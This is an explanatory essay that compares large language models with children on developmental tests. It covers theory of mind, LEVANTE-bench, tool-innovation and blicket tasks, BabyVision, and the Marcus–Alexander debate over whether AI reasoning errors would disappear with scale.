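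Broader tests also give uneven results. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to recognise a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests suggested that it could make the necessary inference but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion. Meta's Llama 2 appeared to beat people at faux pas, but this was probably because it tended to assume that people were ignorant, so GPT-4 probably had the better understanding despite its lower score.

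### False beliefs during training

If an ability develops in a model as it does in a child, the simpler skills it depends on should come first. Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Sean Trott tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), using saved copies of the Pythia models and of a second open family, Olmo2. In each of their 192 stories, one character moves an object while another either watches or is away. They measured whether each model gave a higher probability to the object's old location or its new one.

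Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest Olmo2 model. The two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, rose above chance, but only late in pretraining. The 13-billion-weight model learned to report where the object was before it learned to predict false beliefs, as we would expect if the second skill depends on the first. A parallel study by Tom Kouwenhoven and others found that Olmo2 learned grammar much earlier than it learned to handle false beliefs. These findings give some support to the claim about order, but only at the coarse level seen in earlier studies.

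The ability was inconsistent. When a story ended with what the absent character "thinks", the model tended to name the old location, which was correct. When it ended with where the character "looks", the model did worse than chance, making the same mistake as most three-year-olds. But "thinks" also made the model more likely to name the old location when the character had watched the object move, and even when the question was about the person who moved it. Further training after pretraining, on examples and human preferences, made the model much better at false-belief stories that used "looks", but didn't fix its problem with "thinks".

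The model also couldn't reliably identify who had put the object in its first location, although it predicted that person's beliefs best. A child who passes a false-belief task can normally remember who did what. A model that gives the same answers but can't reliably do this has probably learned several partly separate habits, including one triggered by the word "thinks".

### LEVANTE-bench

A single test can't show whether a model matches children overall. That requires several tests taken by the same children, which LEVANTE-bench provides. Besides the four tasks described earlier, it includes a false-belief and emotion task with pictures, and a matrix reasoning task with puzzles like Raven's matrices. Tan and colleagues had 309,108 answers from 1,547 children.

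Each child answered only some of the questions, because the test adjusts to how well the child is doing. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated each child's ability on each task and each question's difficulty, using a formula like the one in Frank's model of word learning, with an adjustment for guessing. They could then estimate how the children would have done on the questions they never saw, and compare the children with models that had seen every question.

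The models' scores would give very different ages on different tasks. GPT 5.3 correctly answered every mathematics question kept in the analysis, which put it at the top of a scale made for children up to 12. It scored near chance on mental rotation, as did every other model in the study. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. Special-purpose image networks can already solve mental rotation problems, so not all neural networks have this weakness.

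The study's best evidence for some kind of shared scale is that the order of the tasks by difficulty was broadly the same for the more capable models as for children. The match was imperfect mainly because models did so well on vocabulary and so badly on mental rotation. Within a task, there was only a modest match between the questions that were hard for models and those that were hard for children. For example, counting the objects in a picture was the hardest kind of mathematics question for models, while children had more trouble with multiplication.

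Tan and colleagues also compared wrong answers. For each question they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ d ln(d/m)

where d is the share of children who chose an option, m is the share of the model's attempts that chose it, and the sum runs over all the options. D is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose that 50% of children choose the right picture, 40% choose a tempting wrong one and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that is also right half the time but spreads its mistakes evenly has a D of 0.23. The measure can therefore separate a model that makes children's mistakes from one that merely has the same score.

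In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models were closest to the children with the lowest ability, who were often the youngest, and larger models were closer to more able children. Guessing may explain a good part of this apparent development. If struggling children spread their answers 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, a model that picks at random would match them closely, with a D of only 0.02. In mathematics, for example, Qwen 0.8B with the basic prompt scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Vocabulary and matrix reasoning showed no such pattern, and how well a model matched the children depended more on which model it was.

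### What one age leaves out

There is a serious argument for the claim that a model has an overall level. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported that, across hundreds of language models, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as Spearman found in people. If models' abilities are also correlated, we can learn something useful about a model from a single score.

The score is a mental age in the full sense only if the model's vocabulary score, mathematics score and so on are all close to the averages for children of a single age. Models can improve on everything at once without ever meeting this condition, because their abilities rise in different proportions from children's. GPT 5.3 does not meet it on LEVANTE-bench, and ConceptNet didn't meet it even on five subtests that were all verbal.

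An average doesn't show which abilities are strong, and forecasters often need to know that. GPT-4 got a mental age of six for false beliefs in the same year that OpenAI reported it had passed a bar exam. Treating six as its overall level would have badly underestimated it, while starting from the bar exam could as easily have led someone to overestimate how well it understood that people can see into a transparent bag. Forecasters who describe models by school grade face the same problem. Listing each score separately avoids both mistakes and shows whether a later model has improved where the earlier one was weak.

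If a model's level were a single quantity, it should also be possible to lower it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, told models to behave like children of particular ages on ten tasks based on a standard IQ test. Most still answered as well as they could, so their scores changed little or irregularly with the age requested. Detailed instructions about how children of each age reason helped the stronger models match the requested age, but mostly on language tasks. Memory and visual reasoning were much harder to adjust.

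### Whether the test measures the same thing

A profile is useful only if its tests measure the same abilities in a model as in a child. In one common memory test, a psychologist reads out a list of digits and the child repeats it. The score measures how much a person can hold in mind, and six-year-olds usually manage four or five digits and adults about seven. A language model that has the list in its input can repeat hundreds of digits, but this mainly shows that it can copy text, so an age based on its score would be meaningless.

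Kosinski argued that either models that pass false-belief tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it, in which case decades of research on children are in doubt. Ullman rejects this choice because a test can be valid for people but not for machines. Psychologists know a lot about children besides their test scores, including that children can't have read thousands of similar stories. As an example of what such reading can do, Heaven (2023) reports in *Large language models aren't people* that an engineer found GPT-4 solved all ten coding problems from before 2021, but none of ten from after its training data ended.

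Kosinski's new stories and controls make memorisation a less likely explanation for GPT-4's results, but they can't show how it reached its answers. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about theory of mind in these models to the fact that some researchers ask only whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others want it to reach them by the same computation.

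In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, for the computation that solves the task. They found a group of components in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to false beliefs, but also to outdated photographs, such as a photograph of a cat in a basket after the cat has moved to a box. They respond similarly in tasks that don't use ordinary language.

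Psychologists have used the photograph task with children for decades because it has the same structure as a false-belief task but doesn't involve anyone's mind. Autistic children often pass it but fail the false-belief task, which suggests that people use a more specific mechanism to understand beliefs. If a model relies mostly on the general mechanism, we can infer less from its success than from a child's about how it would handle people's wishes, lies or embarrassment. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

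Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend studying models the way researchers study animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and looking for several kinds of evidence that agree. For practical purposes, the evidence should include what a model's test score predicts about its other behaviour. Children's scores are meaningful because psychologists checked them against schoolwork and everyday behaviour. If a company wants to know whether a model can keep track of what a customer has and hasn't been told, it would learn more from testing the model on realistic conversations than from finding the age at which children get the same score on stories about popcorn.

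## Tests that young children passed and models failed

Children can also serve as a minimum standard. If four-year-olds pass a test and a model that writes good essays fails it, the model probably lacks something that four-year-olds have. Researchers who argue this way usually name what is missing, and their explanation implies a forecast. For example, if a model fails because it has never acted on the world, training it on more text shouldn't help. Two well-known studies of this kind, from 2023 and January 2026, are now old enough for their forecasts to be checked.

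### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Suppose you have to draw a circle without a compass, and you can use a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The teapot works because you can trace around its base, although most people associate the ruler with a compass. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave problems like this to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. In every problem, one object was associated with the usual tool but couldn't do the job, another looked nothing like the tool but could, and the third was irrelevant.

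The researchers also asked which object went best with the usual tool, and the right answer was the ruler. They treated the circle question as a test of innovation and this one as a test of imitation, since a model could pick up the answer from text. The children watched animations, while the models read the problems as text. Some models changed their answers when the options came in a different order, so the researchers gave them each problem six times, once in every possible order.

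| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Davinci-003 scored far below the 33% expected from random choice on the circle question, probably because it kept picking the ruler, so it shows a stark contrast between imitation and innovation. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-4, which scored 9.3 points below the children. That gap is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4 also scored 5 points below the children on the easier question, so only part of its shortfall had to do with new uses for objects.

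The other task used a "blicket detector", a machine on a screen that lights up and plays music when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Because both the machine and the word are made up, nobody can solve the task by remembering how such machines work. Some detectors need only one blicket and others need a combination. If a child finds that the red and blue blocks do nothing separately but light up the machine together, the child can conclude that this machine needs a pair. Knowing what kind of rule to expect, which psychologists call an overhypothesis, also helps with the next machine, because a child who expects machines to need two blocks can skip testing them one at a time.

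Four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by experimenting with the machine. The researchers described the children's experiments and results in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to work out the rules, although they had the same evidence as the children. Yiu and colleagues don't give percentages for this task, so we can't tell how close the models came. They noticed that some models cited the team's earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

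### Libraries, not young minds

Alison Gopnik, the senior member of the team, is a psychologist at Berkeley known for research on how young children learn. Yiu and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat a language model as an individual agent and then argue about how intelligent it is. They call it a "cultural technology", like writing, print, libraries and the internet, all of which give people access to what other people already know. A library contains more knowledge than any of its readers, but nobody would ask for its mental age. On this view the claims of level and outgrowing are both confused, because there is no young mind to have a level or to grow up. (Some of the same researchers had been working on a paper with the provisional title "How old is LaMDA?", which seems to have come out under a more cautious one.)

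Yiu and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between passing on knowledge and finding out what is true. Children do both. They copy adults so faithfully that they reproduce pointless steps, and they generally believe what people tell them until they see evidence against it. But they also experiment, notice unexpected results, and change their minds. Pretraining rewards a language model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Yiu and colleagues therefore dislike the word "hallucination", because it implies that a model ordinarily distinguishes real from unreal.

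They acknowledge that imitation can produce something new. For example, if you know that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf, you can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They use "innovation" to mean a larger step, to a solution unlike any that people have passed on, and they think it depends on causal knowledge that people get by observing and acting on the world.

It's hard to say where imitation ends. People have often written about tracing around cups and plates, and a model that chooses the teapot may have extended those examples only slightly. Yiu and colleagues sensibly propose treating a text-trained model's success at a task as evidence that the ability can come from text. By that standard, GPT-4's 76% suggests that most of what the circle question measures can come from text, perhaps with help from the pictures and human feedback also used in its training. The task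 would then be a poor test of innovation, even though children find it easy.

They were also sceptical that larger models would close the gap, and compared scaling up to building a very tall tower to reach the moon. A child, they wrote, doesn't get better at dealing with the world "by increasing their brain capacity". That is doubtful, since children's working memory and processing speed improve for years, but it makes clear their prediction that more of the same training wouldn't be enough.

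### Newer models and new theorems

Models' scores were already rising when the study came out. In a May 2023 draft, *Imitation versus Innovation*, the researchers called language models "much less capable than both adults and children" at finding new uses for objects. They hadn't yet tested GPT-4. When they added it for the published version in October, they wrote that it was still not as innovative as adults, and did not repeat the comparison with children for GPT-4 specifically. OpenAI's davinci-003 had scored 9%, and GPT-4, released about four months later, scored 76%. There don't seem to be published results on this task for the leading models of 2026. They would probably do well, but the task may now be in their training data.

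The blicket task, in which the player works out which blocks start a machine, has remained difficult for newer models. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave models a text version and let them choose their own experiments. The models reliably understood machines that a single block could start but had trouble with machines that needed a combination, even when the evidence was equally strong. This held across model families and sizes. Adults make the same mistake, but Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and others reported in 2014 that preschoolers make it less often, presumably because they have fewer fixed expectations about how machines work. So the models' errors resembled those of adults more than those of children. This fits the cultural-technology view rather well, since a system that learns from adults' writing might be expected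 to pick up adults' assumptions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a model as a child under four.

Gopnik still holds this view, and *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) explains it through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that comes to life and often escapes its maker's control. Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation that talk of a superintelligent agent taking over the world repeats this old story and misdescribes current systems. In the folk tale of stone soup, a stranger offers to make soup from only a stone, then persuades the villagers to improve it with carrots and onions. The stone corresponds to the learning algorithm, and the vegetables to everything people have written and photographed and the corrections they have given the model.

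Mathematics now provides the strongest evidence against the claim that models can't innovate. Yiu and colleagues wrote that innovation "questions the conventional wisdom that is the training corpus for AI systems". A result from October 2026 overturned a piece of that conventional wisdom. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the known methods took roughly *n*² steps, and many papers in computer science assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that this assumption is false by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, though the improvement is tiny in practice. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it.

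Gopnik could answer that a proof is an unusual kind of discovery because it can be checked without looking at the world. Leading models also now get a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards them for being correct rather than for resembling human text. Yiu and colleagues said in 2023 that some reinforcement-learning systems come closer to seeking truth than ordinary language models do, although the two they tried on the blicket task did poorly. So their claim may still be correct about a system that only learns to predict text and images. But they also said of large language models in general that "they are not innovators themselves", which was wrong as a prediction about the next few years of such models. The proofs are little evidence of whether models can find out how an unfamiliar machine works by experimenting on it, as the four-year-olds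 did.

### BabyVision

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument about seeing. They collected 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, guided by textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The solver might have to trace a tangled line to the right bin, count the cubes in a stack, including hidden ones, or find the small figure in a crowd that differs from the rest. About two-thirds of the questions require the model to answer in its own words or numbers, so guessing doesn't help much.

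Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults counted every stack of cubes correctly, while no leading commercial model counted more than about one in five correctly. Yet these models did very well on university-level questions about pictures. The same pattern leads Luo and colleagues to think models lack core knowledge.

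The comparison with children comes from a much smaller test. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school (20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12) in a 45-minute class period. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

On a 20-question test, 20 points is four questions. A model that would get half of all such puzzles right in the long run would typically score about 11 points above or below 50% on a random 20. The gap was probably real, since the adults' lead on the full set of 388 puzzles was so large, but it is uncertain how many years of childhood it represents. No child took the full test, so the 49.7% can't be matched to an age, and neither can the higher scores that companies have reported since.

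The tasks are also more varied than the name suggests. Chen and colleagues describe them as testing abilities that people develop before language. That may be true of telling two shapes apart, but it is hardly true of working out which flat pattern folds into a given cube, a task on which even the adults scored 78%.

Their explanation for the failures is that a model turns a picture into something like a description and then reasons about the description. This works for "a red car on a road" but works badly for the exact curve of an edge. In one example, Gemini had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A person would follow each line by eye, but Gemini described a line's route in words, curving down and to the left and then along the bottom, and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

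Chen and colleagues concluded that progress would probably require new architectures that preserve visual information while the model reasons. They had some evidence that larger models and reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough. In one family of open models, going from 4 billion to 235 billion weights raised the score only from 14.6% to 22.2%. Reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles raised an 8-billion-weight model's overall score from 13.1% to 17.9% but slightly lowered its score on following lines and paths.

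### How the scores rose

The scores then rose quickly. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that Qwen3.6-27B got 28.9% and its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, got 65.7%. Both models have 27 billion weights, so the improvement did not come from a larger model. It also does not appear to have come from the kind of new architecture that Chen and colleagues expected to be necessary, since the newer model builds on the architecture of the Qwen3.5 series. Most of the improvement presumably came from training.

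The model also improved far more on BabyVision, where it gained 37 points, than on two other visual tests. Between the same two models, the score on a test about real-world photographs rose from 84.1% to 85.9%, and the score on a test about scientific charts rose from 78.4% to 83.7%. This difference suggests that the developers worked on the particular weakness BabyVision exposed. They may have improved the model's handling of fine detail in general, or trained it on many similar puzzles, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

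Letting a model write and run code added another large gain. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 65.7% to 85.6% with a code interpreter. Code can crop a picture, enlarge part of it or read the colour of each pixel. To find the odd figure in a crowd, for instance, a program can cut out the figures and subtract one from another to reveal any differences. To follow a line of a distinctive colour, it can move from each pixel to the next matching one. The model still has to work out what to measure, but it no longer has to find the answer visually.

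In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published scores for several models that could use the programming language Python (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7%. By November a site that collects reported results listed scores of up to 82.0% without tools and 95.4% with Python. The higher score would put the best model level with the adults, but these two figures are less certain than those the developers published themselves.

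Model size made some difference, but it can't be the main explanation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many as Qwen3.8-27B, although it uses only some of them at a time. In a separate study, it scored about 55% without tools and with pictures at their original size, while Qwen reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. The two tests may have used different settings, so the ranking isn't reliable, but the hundredfold difference in size evidently didn't give Kimi K3 a large advantage.

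### Enlarging the picture

In a separate study, *ResVision*, posted in December, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also asked whether the models could see the puzzles properly. They changed the size of the pictures and left the models' weights alone.

The Qwen vision-language model that Zhan and colleagues examined divides a picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and converts each square into one visual token, which the language part of the model uses much as it uses a text token. The conversion blurs fine detail. Zhan and colleagues could reconstruct the original squares from the tokens reasonably well only for patterns that repeat less than about 0.77 times per square, or once every 42 pixels. Four narrow stripes on a shoe in a photograph may fall within two squares, and the model counts three. When the photograph is enlarged to four times the width and height, the stripes cover eight squares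 and the model counts four. Enlarging adds no information, since every stripe was already visible in the original.

Their method picks an enlargement for each picture. Let *f* be the number of times a fine pattern repeats per pixel, which they estimate from the busiest parts of the picture. The factor is

s = 32*f* / 0.77

so a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels (*f* = 0.1) calls for an enlargement of about 4.2 times. A limit on the total number of tokens keeps large pictures from becoming too expensive. In a fuller version, the model can also ask for a close-up of any region, and it receives the close-up together with the whole picture, marked to show where the close-up came from.

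| BabyVision score | Original size | Resized | Resized, with close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | about 55% | 74.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 70.9% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 50.6% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 57.5% | 59.4% |

Resizing alone closed about a fifth of the gap between GLM's score and the adults' 94.1%, and about half of the gap for Qwen and Kimi. That is a lot for a change that involved no training. But it also made Qwen's average input 2.4 times as long across a wide range of tests, so the model had more to work with and needed more computation. Averaged over 29 tests of answering questions about pictures, the gain from resizing was between 0.7 and 2.7 points, and some scores fell.

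Part of the remaining deficit came from how the model used the visual information it received. Zhan and colleagues placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in an image strip ten tokens wide. A simple statistical classifier could recover the correct number from the visual tokens every time, so the language model's input contained the information it needed. The model was nearly always right when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and always wrong when there were more. It seemed to count by moving along one token at a time, which fails when two shapes share a token. More reasoning also improved results. With close-ups available, Kimi K3 scored 58.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.8% at its highest.

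So much of what looked like missing ability was a matter of performance, in the linguists' sense, at least for these four models. Chen and colleagues tested different models, and we don't know how much resizing would have helped Gemini 3 Pro Preview in January. They do seem to have been right about puzzles that involve following lines and paths. Even with resizing and close-ups, the four models averaged only 50.7% on these, compared with 90.4% on recognising patterns. The adults got 94.6% on the line and path puzzles. Enlarging the picture makes a tangled line clearer, but the model still has to follow it through every crossing.

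### Whether the models outgrew it

Taken literally, the claim that models will outgrow their present failures as they advance held up well on BabyVision. Within about six months of the study, most of the failures had disappeared, provided that the model could use Python. Someone who expected scores to rise would have made a better forecast than someone who expected no improvement without a new architecture.

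But these gains came from developers training new models, giving them code to measure with, letting them reason for longer and, in Zhan and colleagues' study, enlarging the pictures, not from the models maturing as children do. A child who has learned to follow a tangled line can do it anywhere, while many of the models' gains depend on the set-up. Without its code interpreter, Qwen3.8-27B still gets a third of the puzzles wrong. A company that bought a model for its 90% score and then ran it without Python, at a low reasoning setting and on small pictures, could get results much closer to January's.

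It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond these puzzles. Chen and colleagues published their questions, and developers began to report scores on them, which gives everyone a reason to train for that kind of puzzle. If models had overcome a general weakness, they should also do well on unfamiliar tests that people find easy. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark Scale AI published in October 2026, the top model scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%. That 39.5-point gap is nearly as large as the 44.4-point gap between the best model and the adults on BabyVision in January. Mental rotation, where every model in LEVANTE-bench scored near chance, may be another lasting weakness.

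New benchmarks almost always show a gap, however, because there is little reason to publish one that models already pass. A team looking for tasks that people can do and models can't will probably find some, even if the number of such tasks is shrinking fast. The gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense therefore shows that models still have weaknesses, but not that they have failed to improve. To find out whether the gains on BabyVision carried over to the new test, somebody would have to give it to the models of January 2026 under the same conditions and see how much worse they do than newer models.

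## Marcus, Alexander and the errors of GPT

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued publicly about whether language models would stop making their simplest mistakes. Marcus thought the mistakes showed that the systems had no model of the world, while Alexander compared the mistakes to a child's. Both made predictions, several of which can now be checked.

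### The questions

Marcus began with GPT-2, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). He gave the model the beginnings of sentences and let it continue. When two trophies stood on a table and someone added another, GPT-2 put the total at five. It correctly matched growing up in Athens with speaking Greek, but it matched Mykonos with Creole. Marcus treated the model as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, because GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of text with almost nothing built in. He concluded that the idea had failed so far and that it was time to consider other approaches. The Next Web (2020) turned this into a claim about AI's level of intelligence, saying that AI was "still dumber than a baby".

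Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reported similar failures in GPT-3, the next model, in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained suit trousers owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer wears it to court. The model could answer the juice question if Marcus and Davis rewrote it as multiple choice, with an introduction about safe and dangerous mixtures. They didn't think this helped much, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

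In June 2022 Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The newer model got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked it. He gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now answered that there were three trophies, and its thirsty person took a sip and survived. Its lawyer still wore the bathing suit but gave an excuse, so Alexander awarded half a point. He concluded that Marcus's examples each tended to get fixed in the next model, within a year or two.

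### One five-year-old

Marcus's argument assumes that no one with a model of the world would make such mistakes. Alexander tested this by asking a five-year-old the questions, and the child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that five-year-olds reason the way adults do, only worse, and aren't missing a part of the brain. He suggested that a brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds up layers of abstraction until some of them look like logic. If so, weak reasoning is an early form of strong reasoning, and a large enough network might develop in the same way. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether this was true.

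As a measurement, the comparison is very weak. Alexander didn't say how many questions the child answered, but the percentages fit 11 and 9.5 out of 15, and his two lists have 15 prompts between them. The child's lead would then be a question and a half. With so few questions, a gap of less than about five could easily be due to chance. The selection also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since each question was chosen because an earlier GPT had failed it, and nobody had picked questions that children fail.

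The two may also have lost points for different reasons. GPT-3 correctly named the language people speak in Mykonos, which few five-year-olds could do. But when asked about a bottle that broke and lost all its water, it answered that a third of a litre was left inside. Most five-year-olds would know the bottle was empty. Alexander didn't report which questions the child missed, so we can't check whether the errors were alike.

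If even one five-year-old fails some of these questions but has at least the beginnings of a world model, then failing them doesn't prove that a learner has none. But it doesn't follow that GPT-3's successors would improve as the child would. We have seen many five-year-olds grow up, whereas in 2022 the only comparable evidence about GPT came from a few versions of one family of models.

Alexander gave other examples of people reasoning badly, including one from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. Luria told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. Asked what colour the bears there were, the man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. This is also weak evidence, since he may have been able to draw the conclusion but refused to vouch for it. Marcus objected in *Does AI really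 need a paradigm shift* that human failings are the wrong standard anyway, because nobody would call a machine intelligent for being as bad at arithmetic as people are.

### Marcus's reply and Pinker's distinction

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that the models were improving but thought the underlying problem remained. He also passed on Davis's good objection that Alexander had retested only the questions an older model got wrong, and so couldn't tell whether the newer model had got worse at others.

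This kind of retest can show progress where there is none. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. It will get about 50 of 100 questions wrong, and if we ask it those 50 again, it will get about 25 right. When Davis ran all of the *GPT-3, Bloviator* questions on the newer model, he found only a modest improvement, and the newer model failed some questions that the older one had passed. Marcus added that published examples might have entered the training data. Alexander had tried to guard against this by also asking similar questions of his own.

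Davis also tested adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, a new technique that had raised GPT-3's scores on some tests. He wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 produced the answer nine months, with the explanation that burying the cow takes a few hours and a new cow takes nine months to be born.

Marcus then proposed a bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis full access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Marcus and Davis would very probably have succeeded, given GPT-4's later trouble with transparent containers. But the bet couldn't settle Marcus and Alexander's argument, which was about whether such faults would keep disappearing.

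Steven Pinker, with whom Marcus had worked on his dissertation, separated two questions that the argument had combined. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and the engineering question is whether making such models bigger will produce better AI. The answers can differ, just as an aeroplane can fly without working like a bird. A blunder that no person would make is evidence on the scientific question, as is the data gap between models and children. The blunder matters to the engineering question only if bigger models still make it. Pinker doubted that making models bigger would get rid of these blunders.

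The comparison with a five-year-old is mainly relevant to the scientific question. For the engineering question, Alexander had a better argument in the same post, one that doesn't rely on comparing models with children. He argued that models might work quite differently from people and still be powerful.

### Grading the predictions

Alexander ended his post with five predictions. Marcus agreed to bet on the last two and gave his own odds, shown here as the chance that Alexander would be right.

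| Prediction from 2022 | Alexander | Marcus | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than 2022's best | 97% | Basically agreed | True in substance |
| Before 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Thought "deep-learning-based" too vague | True for most text questions, less so for pictures |
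| The first widely accepted AGI will descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 90% | Thought "descendant" too vague | Open |
| It will also do without deliberately added symbolic systems | 66% | 20% | Open |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% | Open |

Alexander suggested beating a ten-year-old as a standard for the 66% prediction. The best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of questions that people find easy and that make a model look absurd when it gets them wrong. The test has 136 groups of four similar questions. In each group, at least one of five models from early 2026 had failed the original question at least once, and at least three of four people had solved it.

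OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time without tools. People averaged 90.8% on the original questions. Both selection rules put the models at a disadvantage, since one kept questions that models had failed and the other dropped questions that people found hard. Nobody gave the test to ten-year-olds, but they would presumably do no better than the people in the study. So I think Alexander's prediction came true about three years early, at least for single answers from the best models.

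Marcus's central complaint was unreliability, and the evidence on this is more mixed. Kelly and colleagues also asked each question four times and counted a group of four questions as solved only if all sixteen answers were right. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 92.4% of groups and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have solved only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), so most of them must come from a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Nobody asked people the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human figure for comparison.

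The study also supports the suspicion that similar scores can have different causes. The kinds of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had particular trouble counting objects in pictures.

Alexander made a separate bet about image generators. In June 2022 they could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought solving them would take a real model of the world, and the two men bet $100. On June 1, 2025, the best generator would draw ten pictures of each of five scenes. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten was right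 in every detail.

Alexander declared victory that September, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, after Google's Imagen drew three scenes that he considered correct. (Imagen wouldn't draw people, so robots took their place.) Professional evaluators accepted only one of the three, and he withdrew the claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that AI got two of the five scenes right in January 2024, and that ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five right by the three-year deadline. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed the win.

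The terms of the bet were generous. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one correct picture per scene (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and would win about 77% of the time. GPT-4o did much better, getting all five scenes right on the first try. It still failed on a more crowded scene, in which a fox with lipstick held a basketball and read a newspaper while a raven on its shoulder held a key.

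### What removed the errors

The subtitle of Alexander's first post was "AI Size Solves Flubs", but size was only one of the causes.

Scale is best at reducing errors that break a consistent pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the examples of spelling mistakes and unmatched parentheses, which large models rarely produce. Training larger models on more text probably also explains much of the improvement on questions about which language people speak in a given place.

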